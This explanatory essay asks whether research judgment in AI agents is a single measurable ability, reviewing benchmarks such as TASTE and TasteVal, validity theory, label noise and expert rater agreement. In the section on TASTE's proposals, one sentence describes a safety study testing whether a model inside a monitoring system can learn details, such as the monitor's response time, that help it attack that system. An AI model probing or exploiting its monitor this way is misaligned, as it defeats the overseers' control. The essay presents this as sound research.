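# Is Research Judgment One Measurable Ability in AI Agents?

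## Research judgment and the ways it is scored

Research judgment is the ability to choose well among problems, experiments and interpretations before anyone knows how they will turn out. Machine-learning researchers usually call it "research taste". Research agents are AI models that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps. Judgment matters for them because an agent that writes flawless code can still use its whole budget on the wrong experiments. Several groups published tests of research judgment in 2025 and 2026. The tests differ a good deal in what a model has to do, and it is unclear whether they measure one ability or several.

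### One agent, two experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, gives an example task in which an agent selects training data for a small language model. The agent must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and it has 40 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but the score is the trained model's average prediction error across the nine languages, weighted equally. The paper also gives a sensible first experiment, a plain baseline with about 55.5 million tokens per language, no filtering, and default training settings. There isn't enough Zulu text to fill its share, so the baseline goes through it more than four times.

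Suppose the baseline has finished and the agent is choosing between two next runs. It could train again on the same documents in a different shuffled order to learn how far the score moves by chance, though this almost certainly won't improve the score. Or it could remove the spam, menus and cookie notices and train on what remains, which might. But if the filter lowers the error by 0.02 and the agent doesn't know whether a reshuffle alone moves the error by 0.005 or by 0.05, it has learned very little from the run.

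This episode involves at least five kinds of decision. The first is choosing the problem, which the agent did not do; somebody else decided that selecting multilingual text was worth 40 GPU hours. The second is designing the experiment, which means turning "does filtering help?" into a run that can answer the question, for instance by keeping the baseline's language shares and training settings so that only the filter differs. The third is predicting the result, which Jaffe and Sherburn treat as a means to an end, since an agent that can forecast an outcome accurately need not run the experiment. The fourth is interpreting the result, which here means deciding what to make of the 0.02. The fifth is deciding when to stop, both within a run (the agent can watch the error fall as training proceeds, and cancel) and between runs, when it has tried an idea enough times.

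On paper these come apart easily. An agent could forecast results well and still cling to a failing idea for ten hours.

### Definitions that pick out different parts

The published definitions of research judgment cover different decisions, although the tests have similar names. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores a model on whether it picks the AI safety research proposals that experienced safety researchers prefer. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark is called Taste-Bench, defines taste as choosing the better direction at a decision fork, a point in a run where two or more directions are open. Later work on record shows which direction was better. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they measure how efficiently a model uses computing power for experiments on a problem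 that the benchmark supplies. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and uses citations as a proxy for impact. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition, "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions", but measures taste by how fast papers gain citations.

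In the case of the agent with the web text, a panel of experts might well prefer the rerun as sound practice, while the record might show that the branch that filtered straight away ended with the lower error. An agent that chose the rerun would then have good judgment by the panel's standard but bad judgment by the recorded error. Under a citation standard, neither option would count for much, because that standard depends on whether anyone would cite a paper on the subject.

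Loose definitions are common across AI evaluation. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and found that about half tested abstract phenomena without a clear, uncontested definition. Only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### Four families of measures

In an expert rating, a human researcher reads a written proposal or a description of a decision, then gives it a score (Baig and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5) or states a preference between two options. A model is then scored by how often it agrees with the humans. In the web-text case, a panel would read and rate both plans. Because no model has to be trained, expert ratings can be used where experiments are slow or where no clear measure of success exists. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences are a proxy for one aspect of research judgment.

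A forced-choice score is the share of questions on which a model picks the option labelled as better from a fixed set, usually of two, without seeing the label. The label can come from experts, recorded results or citation counts, so forced-choice scores overlap with expert ratings. TASTE, for example, is a forced-choice test with expert labels. The scoring rule also matters. Pan and colleagues ask every question twice, with the options in both orders, and give credit only if both answers are right. Under that rule, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first option scores zero. Baig and colleagues average over the two orders, so guessing scores 50%. A score of 45% would therefore be well above chance on Pan and colleagues' test but below chance on Baig and colleagues' test.

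Process metrics are counts or rates taken from the record of a run, such as how often the agent repeats an experiment to check for noise, how many changes it combines in a single run, and how often it abandons an idea midway. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such habits in their transcripts. These metrics don't require an answer key, but someone still has to decide whether higher or lower values are better. More repetition isn't always better, for example, because an agent that spends 40 hours rerunning its baseline learns only how noisy the baseline is.

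Outcome scores start from the finished product. Jaffe and Sherburn compute two. One places the final result $y$ on a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the best human expert scores 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

If the weak submission had an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the agent 3.8, the agent would score 1.2. The other score divides the computing the expert needed to reach a given result by the computing the model needed, so a model that needs 20 GPU hours where the expert needed 40 scores 2. Both methods reduce the whole run to one number, which can't distinguish a wise rerun in hour three from a lucky filter in hour thirty or from good code. Pan and colleagues argue for scoring single forks because execution quality and the environment shape an outcome along with the decision.

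### From a score to an ability

The final error on the nine languages can be observed directly, but research judgment is a construct, a property inferred from scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which are directly observable and can serve as a standard for checking a measure. In its example, a system's success on mathematics-olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear-algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because that claim is further from what was measured. Similarly, a score is better evidence that an agent chose a good filter than that it has good research judgment. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of research judgment.

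Part of that evidence is the score's reliability, the share of its variation that is not noise. If one agent attempts the web-text task six times and its results vary as widely as those of six different agents, the score has low reliability and a ranking based on it means little. Low reliability also limits how strongly two tests can correlate. In the standard theory of test scores, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.5 even if they measured the same thing.

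Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that target the same construct. For example, agents that do well on a two-option quiz about data selection should also finish the full task with lower error. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure differs from measures of something else. If the quiz ranks agents in exactly the same order as a coding test, it may be measuring coding ability. Method variance is variation in scores that comes from the test format. An agent that tends to pick the first option will do so in quizzes on both web text and contract law, so its two scores will be similar for a reason unrelated to either subject.

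### Campbell and Fiske's test

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, so no one can tell from a single score which of the two produced it. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations.

If the traits are research judgment and coding skill, and the methods are a quiz and a full project, each AI model has four scores. The two judgment scores should have a clearly positive correlation. That correlation should be stronger than the one between the judgment quiz and the coding project, which differ in both trait and method. It should also be stronger than the correlation between the judgment quiz and the coding quiz, which is a harder requirement because the two quizzes share a format. With three or more traits,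 the pattern of correlations among the traits should also look the same under every method.

Measures fail this test more often than one might expect. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data on schoolchildren from 1934 in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected how children rate each other, but anyone who had only the ratings would have concluded that courteous children are honest.

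A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of other abilities. Three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, while each correlated at between 0.31 and 0.48 with the subtest of mental alertness in the same format. Campbell and Fiske found no support in the data for social intelligence as a separate dimension. Tests of research judgment could similarly fail to distinguish it from general capability.

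Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out three weaknesses of the method: raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, the original guidelines came without significance tests, and trait and method can be hard to tell apart. The third is a real problem here, because a quiz gives the agent two options, the filter and the rerun, whereas in a full run the agent has to think of them itself. This could be called a difference of format, but it could equally be called a difference between judging ideas and having them, which Tong and colleagues define as two separate capabilities.

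The test can be applied to AI simply by using models instead of people. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks. It correlates the ranking of models on each benchmark with their ranking on every other, then checks whether rankings correlate more strongly between benchmarks for the same concept than between benchmarks for different concepts.

### What each view predicts

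The one-ability view has a simple mathematical form, which *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out for AI benchmarks in general. Each score depends on a single underlying ability $g$, to a degree $\lambda$, plus a remainder peculiar to that score:

$$x_k = \lambda_k\, g + \varepsilon_k$$

If the scores are standardised and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their two $\lambda$ values. With one score from each of the four families this gives a fairly sharp prediction. The correlation of ratings with forced choices, times that of process metrics with outcomes, should equal the product from any other way of pairing the four. (Process metrics and outcomes from the same run share that run's luck, so in practice the two should come from different runs.)

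The opposite extreme in *AI Cartography* gives every benchmark its own ability and sets all correlations between benchmarks to zero. That is unlikely for research judgment, because general capability raises most scores together. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores across a set of economic benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds only positive correlations among six well-known benchmarks, although the correlation between a code-writing test and a hard general-knowledge test is just 0.04. A positive correlation between two judgment scores is therefore weak evidence by itself of a shared judgment ability. The views differ on what remains after accounting for general capability and coding skill.

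| Evidence | If research judgment is one ability | If it is several abilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI models ranked by different families of measures | Rankings still agree after allowing for general capability and coding skill | Little agreement remains |
| A change to a model, such as longer reasoning or training on decision forks | Judgment scores move together | Some move and others stay put |
| Ideas judged in advance and then executed | Whoever judges proposals well also foresees results well | Skill at one says little about skill at the other |
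| Human researchers given several judgment tasks | The same people do well throughout | Each task has its own best performers |

Poor measurement can make research judgment look like one ability or several, whichever is true. Two noisy scores will correlate weakly even if both reflect the same ability, and two quizzes in the same format can correlate strongly because of the format. Training on decision forks might make a model better at quizzes without improving its judgment. Low correlations are therefore evidence for several abilities only if each score is reliable, and high correlations are evidence for a single ability only if the methods are really different.

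## Why no answer key exists for the best research direction

Anyone can check a coding test by running the program, but checking a test of research judgment requires knowing which available option was best at the moment of choice. This is hard to know, partly because "best" has no meaning until several conditions are fixed, and even then nobody can observe the answer directly.

### What a direction is worth

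The value of a research direction is its expected result, the average over all the ways the work could turn out from here:

$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_T \mid d,\ h,\ e,\ b\,\right]$$

Here $d$ is the direction, $h$ is the project's current state (its code, data and findings so far), $e$ is whoever executes the work, $b$ is the remaining budget, and $U_T$ is the result as of date $T$. Pan and colleagues define the better direction nearly the same way, as the one with the higher expected outcome given the record up to the fork, but they leave the executor, budget and date implicit.

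Changing any of these four conditions can reverse which direction is best. Take the agent that selects web text in nine languages, and suppose it has 30 GPU hours left and two options. It could build a learned filter for low-quality documents, which takes 25 hours, works with probability 0.7, and lowers the error by 0.10 if it works. Or it could adjust the language shares, which takes 8 hours and reliably lowers the error by 0.05. (The figures are invented.)

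| Conditions | Filter | Language shares | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, judged after 30 hours | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.05 | Filter |
| State: simple rules have already removed most of the spam, so a working filter gains only 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 | 0.05 | Shares |
| Executor: a weaker programmer gets the filter working with probability 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.05 | Shares |
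| Budget: 15 hours left | 0 | 0.05 | Shares |
| Date: judged after 10 hours | 0 | 0.05 | Shares |

Pan and colleagues use a software example to show why it matters when work is judged. A clean implementation and a hasty one pass the same tests when first written, and the clean one proves better only later, by making changes easier.

The question "should the agent build the filter?" has no answer until someone specifies all four conditions. Two experts who disagree about it may be imagining different programmers. The executor is also easy to overlook in AI agents. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that an agent's score partly reflects its scaffold, the software around the model that handles search, tools and recovery from errors. The right choice could therefore depend on the scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by giving all their human experts the same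 coding model, Opus 4.8, and the same limits on computing and time. That makes the attempts comparable but ties the results to Opus 4.8, since a direction that is too fiddly for that model might be the best one for its successor.

### The branch nobody ran

Fixing the conditions clarifies the question but doesn't answer it. If the agent builds the filter and the error falls by 0.06, nobody knows how much it would have fallen if the agent had adjusted the language shares instead. Trying that afterwards would be a different experiment, because the project now includes the filter.

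A human laboratory usually can't find out what a different research direction would have produced, because it can't spend the same year twice. AI agents are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can copy a project's files and restart from that point. Pan and colleagues use forks that already exist, where separate attempts at one task reach an equivalent point and then diverge. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, has a separate executor attempt every experiment that the agents propose. Both approaches take more resources as the work gets longer, and neither helps much if a direction will only be judged years later.

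### One run is one draw

Suppose someone runs both directions. The value of a direction is its average result over possible runs, but a single run gives only one sample. The order of the training documents might be lucky, or the agent might introduce a bug in the first hour and never find it.

Say that direction A succeeds with probability 0.6 and direction B with probability 0.4, with all four conditions fixed. A is the better choice. If each direction gets one independent run, there are four possible outcomes:

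| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| B succeeds, A fails | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Both fail | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

Ties can't supply a label, so a benchmark builder would keep only the pairs with different outcomes, which are 52% of the total. Among those, the label favours A in

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 69\%$$

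A perfect judge picks A every time and scores 69%. The other 31% are errors in the answer key, and no judge who lacks knowledge of the future can avoid losing those points. (Pan and colleagues label each fork from one recorded outcome per branch, though they also discard forks whose outcomes don't clearly follow from the decision.)

The ceiling depends on how close the two directions are. If $p$ and $q$ are the success probabilities of the better and worse directions, a perfect judge scores

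$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}$$

Suppose two research directions have independent success probabilities $p$ and $q$, and exactly one of them succeeds. A judge who always picks the direction with the higher probability will be right about 99% of the time if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 60% of the time if they are 0.55 and 0.45. Nobody knows $p$ or $q$ for real research directions, so nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach. A score of 60% could come from perfect judgment on close decisions or mediocre judgment on easy ones.

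More runs help. Suppose each direction gets five runs and counts as successful if at least three of them succeed. The probability that A passes is

$$10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683$$

and by symmetry B passes with probability 0.317. A passes while B fails in 0.683 × 0.683 ≈ 0.466 of cases, and B passes while A fails in 0.317 × 0.317 ≈ 0.101. The benchmark builder keeps 0.567 of the pairs, and the label favours A in 0.466/0.567 of those, or about 82%.

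That improvement takes a lot of compute. One question now takes ten runs, or 400 GPU hours on a task with a budget of 40 GPU hours per run. With 25 runs per direction, a perfect judge would score about 97%, but the question would take 2,000 GPU hours.

Counting which direction wins more often can also mislead if the payoffs are lopsided, as they may well be in research. For example, a steady direction might always lower the error by 0.02, while a risky one lowers it by 0.10 three times in ten and otherwise does nothing. The risky direction has the larger average reduction, 0.03 against 0.02, but the steady one wins 70% of single comparisons, and a majority vote over many comparisons would almost always favour it. Repetition therefore makes the label more likely to be wrong, unless the benchmark builder averages the results instead of counting wins.

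### Directions missing from the list

An answer key built from unlimited runs of A and B would still only show which of those two is better. The best direction might be a third that nobody proposed. An agent choosing web text could remove duplicates, translate documents, repeat the scarce languages more often, or combine several of these in some order, and no one could list every option.

Jaffe and Sherburn's human baseline has this limitation, although they worked hard to make it demanding. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field first. At least two experts attempted each task, so a model that scores above 1 has beaten the best of a few well-prepared people, but how far it fell short of the best possible direction is unknown. This matters less for ranking models than for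 claims about how much room for improvement remains, since all models are compared against the same baseline.

Fixed-choice questions have a related gap. When Pan and colleagues build a question from an agent's abandoned direction and later recovery, they reject the case if nobody could have named the better direction before seeing the failure. This keeps the questions fair but excludes some cases where good judgment would have meant thinking of an option that wasn't obvious.

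### Good decisions that end badly

Experts could judge whether a decision was sensible given what the agent knew, and ignore the results. This is the right standard in principle, but people find it hard to apply once they know what happened.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students were told to evaluate the thinking behind the decision, and rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the decision and the odds were identical. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating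 by 0.70 on average.

The original study had only 20 students, and each saw both versions of every case. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people who each saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

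Results are still relevant to judging a research direction. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the odds, so the man's death gave them no new information about the risk. In research nobody knows the odds, and a result is some evidence about them, just as drawing a card is evidence about an unfamiliar deck. The mistake is to give that evidence too much weight. Suppose a rater knows that one direction succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but not which is which. After seeing A succeed and B fail, the rater should be only 69% confident that A was the better choice, by the same arithmetic as before.

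Outcome bias also limits what a check on labels can show. Pan and colleagues asked two reviewers to examine 100 of their questions. The reviewers first chose a direction, then read summaries of what had happened on each branch and judged which decision was better. Of their 172 clear judgments, 170 agreed with the benchmark's label. This is good evidence that the labels match the record, but weak evidence that the labelled direction had the higher expected result, because reviewers who had seen the outcomes would probably also have endorsed most of the erroneous labels in the example above.

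### Validity without a criterion

Psychologists have no answer key for anxiety or intelligence either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl considered cases where no available criterion is fully adequate, and warned against treating a convenient measure as the criterion. In their example, a psychologist tests for "compulsive rigidity" by noting whether patients count the dots in a figure, then checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If the test and the ratings correlate, the proper conclusion is that both reflect some common factor, and the psychiatrist's opinion has no special authority. A panel of experts rating research proposals is in much the same position as the psychiatrist.

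Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is a network of predictions about how the construct relates to other things, at least some of them observable. For research judgment, the network might predict that experienced researchers outscore beginners in their own field, that models with higher scores get better results when someone else writes the code, and that hiding a project's history from a model lowers its score. Each prediction could fail, but a failure wouldn't show whether the test or the theory was wrong. The people using the test also have to accept roughly the same network. Evidence that a test predicts citations won't persuade someone who thinks research judgment is about using computing power well.

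This approach allows a measure to improve on the standard it started from. The idea of temperature began with objects that felt hot or cold. Mercury thermometers agreed with touch only roughly, but different observers got the same readings, and the readings were related in regular ways to melting points and gas pressure. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why, and touch became minor evidence. Expert ratings of research judgment could likewise be a fallible starting point that better measures later correct. This isn't guaranteed, and it would require regularities as reliable as those found with thermometers.

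Researchers cite this programme more often than they carry it out. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them actually test such networks. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, show one way to do it, by turning the predictions into inequalities that any candidate measure $m$ has to satisfy:

$$\text{Corr}(m, Z) \ge c, \qquad |\text{Corr}(m, W)| \le d, \qquad \frac{\bar{m}_1 - \bar{m}_0}{\sigma_m} \ge \delta$$

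The first two inequalities express convergent and discriminant validity. For research judgment, $Z$ might be results with a fixed programmer and $W$ the ability to type out correct code. The third compares the average scores of two groups that ought to differ, such as experienced researchers and beginners, in units of the measure's standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The researcher must choose and defend the thresholds $c$, $d$ and $\delta$. If several measures pass, the researcher reports the range of conclusions they support. Dell and Rambachan advise using a few predictions involving well-measured quantities rather than many doubtful ones, which seems right for a field where most of the other measures are as new as the one being tested.

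In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argues that validity belongs to the interpretations of test scores and the actions based on them, rather than to the test itself. The current professional standards for testing take a similar position, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes their definition as combining interpretation and use in a single idea. A forced-choice score might justify letting a model decide which of two data filters to try first, but not letting it set a laboratory's agenda. Messick also names two threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a two-option quiz leaves out thinking of the options, or it can measure something irrelevant, such as skill at reading long transcripts. If criterion studies aren't feasible because the criterion is unreliable, Messick allows more reliance on other evidence, provided it adds up to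 a compelling case for the intended use. That case must also cover consequences, so a laboratory that lets a model rank its experiments would need to check how the rankings affect its research.

All this leaves open which evidence to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, worried that without guidance people collect whatever is easiest, and proposed writing out the whole argument from score to conclusion, then testing its most doubtful steps. (Weinfurt (2025), in *The Argument-Based Approach to Validity Applied to Clinical Outcome Assessments*, reports that recent draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration adopts this approach for measures of patients' health.) For a benchmark built from decision forks, the argument would go roughly as follows:

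1. The label marks the direction with the higher expected result.
2. A model that does well on these forks would do well on other forks of the same kind.
3. A model that picks well between two given options also picks well when it has to come up with them.
4. The same holds in other fields, with other executors and budgets.

The claim that a model chooses well between given options in machine-learning projects depends on only the first two steps. The first is doubtful if the labels come from single runs. Rerunning a sample of forks several times and counting how many labels change would test it. A claim about research judgment in general depends on all four steps, and a high score on the original benchmark provides almost no support for the last two.

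Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, think this whole tradition relies on the wrong kind of evidence. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures don't establish either condition, so they think validation should study how the attribute affects the scores. Theirs is a minority position, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that several professional organisations endorse the view closer to Messick's. But the objection has some force here, because general capability could produce most of the correlations that a network for research judgment would predict. Dell and Rambachan concede that passing their inequalities doesn't amount to a causal account of measurement.

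The causal view allows more noise in the labels but requires much stronger evidence that there is an attribute to measure. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a perfect judge scores 69% and a coin-flipper scores 50%, so better judgment raises scores even though nearly a third of the labels are wrong. But an experimenter would also have to identify what differs between models with good and bad judgment, change it without affecting coding or reading ability, and show that scores change as a result. If the experimenter found separate mechanisms for forecasting results, designing experiments and knowing when to stop, a test of any one of them could be valid, but a test of "research judgment" would have no single attribute to measure.

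## Scores based on expert preferences

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, uses the preferences of experienced researchers in place of an answer key. Those preferences can measure research judgment only if researchers largely agree and are rating the same quality. The benchmark's records contain evidence on both points.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred from each proposal a question that might have motivated it. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, the team had 45 prompts. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each prompt, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three. One surviving proposal is to test whether an AI model running inside a monitoring system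 can learn things that help it attack that system, such as how long the monitor takes to respond. The test would compare attacks by a model that has read only the system's specification with attacks by one that has also seen transcripts from inside.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their instructions were to assume two fellows, four months and $15,000 a month for computing, and to judge as if the date were 1 February 2026. This fixed most of the conditions that determine what a research direction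 is worth.

Because every proposal has a score on the same scale, the team could pair proposals from different prompts as well as from the same one. They kept a pair if one researcher, the "anchor rater", was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The label on each pair is the anchor rater's preference.

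### How far the raters agree

To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each rater with the two researchers who had rated the same prompt but discussed it separately. The table gives the rate of agreement for pairs from the same prompt, before any filter for large score gaps, and guessing would give 50%.

| Rater's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
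| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only among strong-confidence judgments, from 59% to 68%, and that rise is uncertain because it rests on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and is only about one standard error. The rise from 53% for everyone's first impressions to 68% for confident judgments after discussion is firmer, at roughly two standard errors.

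Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement more, from 68% to 83% for pairs from the same prompt, though on only 18 comparisons, and from 64% to 79% for pairs from different prompts. On the final 92 pairs, the estimate is 77%. The team calculated it by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the anchor rater, then checking which score was higher. In their summary, Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Without the four most repeated proposals, agreement is about 70%. All of these figures may be a little optimistic because the team used the same ratings to test the filters and to estimate agreement after filtering.

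A simple model shows what such rates imply. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two raters each identify it with probability $a$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% implies that each rater is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. On these assumptions a perfect judge would score 87% on TASTE, so the human figure of 77% is not a ceiling. The model also shows that the filters must have selected easier pairs as well as better raters. Even a label that was always right would agree with a 62%-accurate rater only 62% of the time. (If the raters share a prejudice, they will agree more often than this without being right more often.)

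The filters limit TASTE to clear cases, as judged by very few people. One rater supplied 38 of the 92 labels, three raters including that one supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, a majority of the held-out scores went against the label. A two-point gap also requires at least one proposal with a score of 1, 4 or 5, and only 14 of the 50 proposals have such a score. The filters removed the sort of choice a laboratory faces among several decent-looking proposals, and these researchers hardly agreed on unfiltered choices.

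Baig and colleagues ran into the same problem in a small trial. In December 2025 they generated 40 proposals with a different setup, picked the two they liked best, and entered them in a selection meeting for the fellowship without disclosing their origin. The researchers at the meeting ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals prove little, but the two groups disagreed sharply about the last-placed one, even though Baig and colleagues had thought hard about proposal quality.

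### Whether the raters judge one quality

Low agreement could mean that the raters are judging the same quality carelessly, or that they are judging different qualities. Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions and had a language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These disagreements make up about a third of the total, and more careful reading or a literature search would probably resolve most of them. They are compatible with raters measuring a single quality badly.

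Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise. An experiment could in principle settle these disagreements, so a rater who tends to be right about them is good at forecasting.

In 21% of cases the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability (how feasible the work is) and novelty, a difference no experiment can settle. In one discussion, one researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step on a question, while the other found it unoriginal and preferred a riskier idea. Neither could point to a mistake the other had made, and both kept their rankings. If both researchers forecast equally well, scoring one as having worse judgment would only mean preferring the other's priorities.

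The overall score therefore combines at least a forecast and a set of priorities. People with different priorities can still agree about very good and very bad proposals, which may be why the two-point gap helped so much. But that agreement wouldn't show that they were rating one quality. People would also agree that a fast, cheap, reliable car is better than a slow, expensive, unreliable one, even though speed, price and reliability are different qualities.

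The labels also reflect somewhat unusual priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel, then correlated the answers with the labels. The labels correlated weakly with importance (0.07 to 0.23), negatively with tractability (−0.29 to −0.42) and positively with novelty (0.36 to 0.51). When the same models chose between proposals in the ordinary way, their choices correlated strongly with their own judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their judgments of novelty.

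A rough calculation suggests how much this costs them. If the novelty ratings are approximately normally distributed, with the same spread for both labels, a correlation of $r$ with a balanced two-way label corresponds to an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 give 65% to 72%. Each of the five models would probably have done better on TASTE by picking whichever proposal it considered more novel than it did by picking the one it considered better. That rule has the advantage of hindsight, since it comes from the same 92 labels, and it might fail on new pairs. Still, it suggests that the models can detect much of what the raters reward but don't reward it themselves.

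The instructions may partly explain this. They defined the bottom of the scale as a typical idea from a language model, which encourages raters to mark down anything familiar, and they told raters not to worry much if a project was slightly too large. Under different instructions, the same ten people might have favoured feasible work. A model that picks the project with the more important results loses points here, but it isn't obviously showing poor judgment.

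Other evidence suggests that an AI model can do well on one part of research judgment without doing well on another. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested AI models on empirical political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. A single overall rating like TASTE's would not show this difference.

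### Model scores near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from 41% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5). With 92 independent pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The ranking of the models is also fragile. These scores come from prompts that tell the model to predict one particular researcher's preferences, without giving any details about that researcher. The team also asked each model for its own judgment.

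| Model | Headline score | Asked for its own judgment | Without the four most repeated proposals | Same-prompt pairs, prompt shown | Same-prompt pairs, prompt hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 62% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 52% | 33% | 53% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 56% | 22% | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% | 29% | 31% | 31% |
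| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% | 27% | 22% | 56% |

When asked for its own judgment, Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, ties for first place with Opus 5, a much stronger model from July 2026. This departure from the ranking by general capability could be evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the test measures something other than general capability, but it could also occur if the scores were mostly noise.

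Some of the variation clearly comes from the format. The last two columns cover the 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same prompt. Raters and models saw the same instructions, which were to judge the ideas themselves and ignore how well they answered the prompt. On many of these pairs, the models instead judged how well the proposals answered the prompt. Hiding the prompt raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points on average, while their average accuracy on pairs from different prompts didn't change. Close attention to the prompt is usually useful in a language model, but here it lowers a score meant to reflect research judgment.

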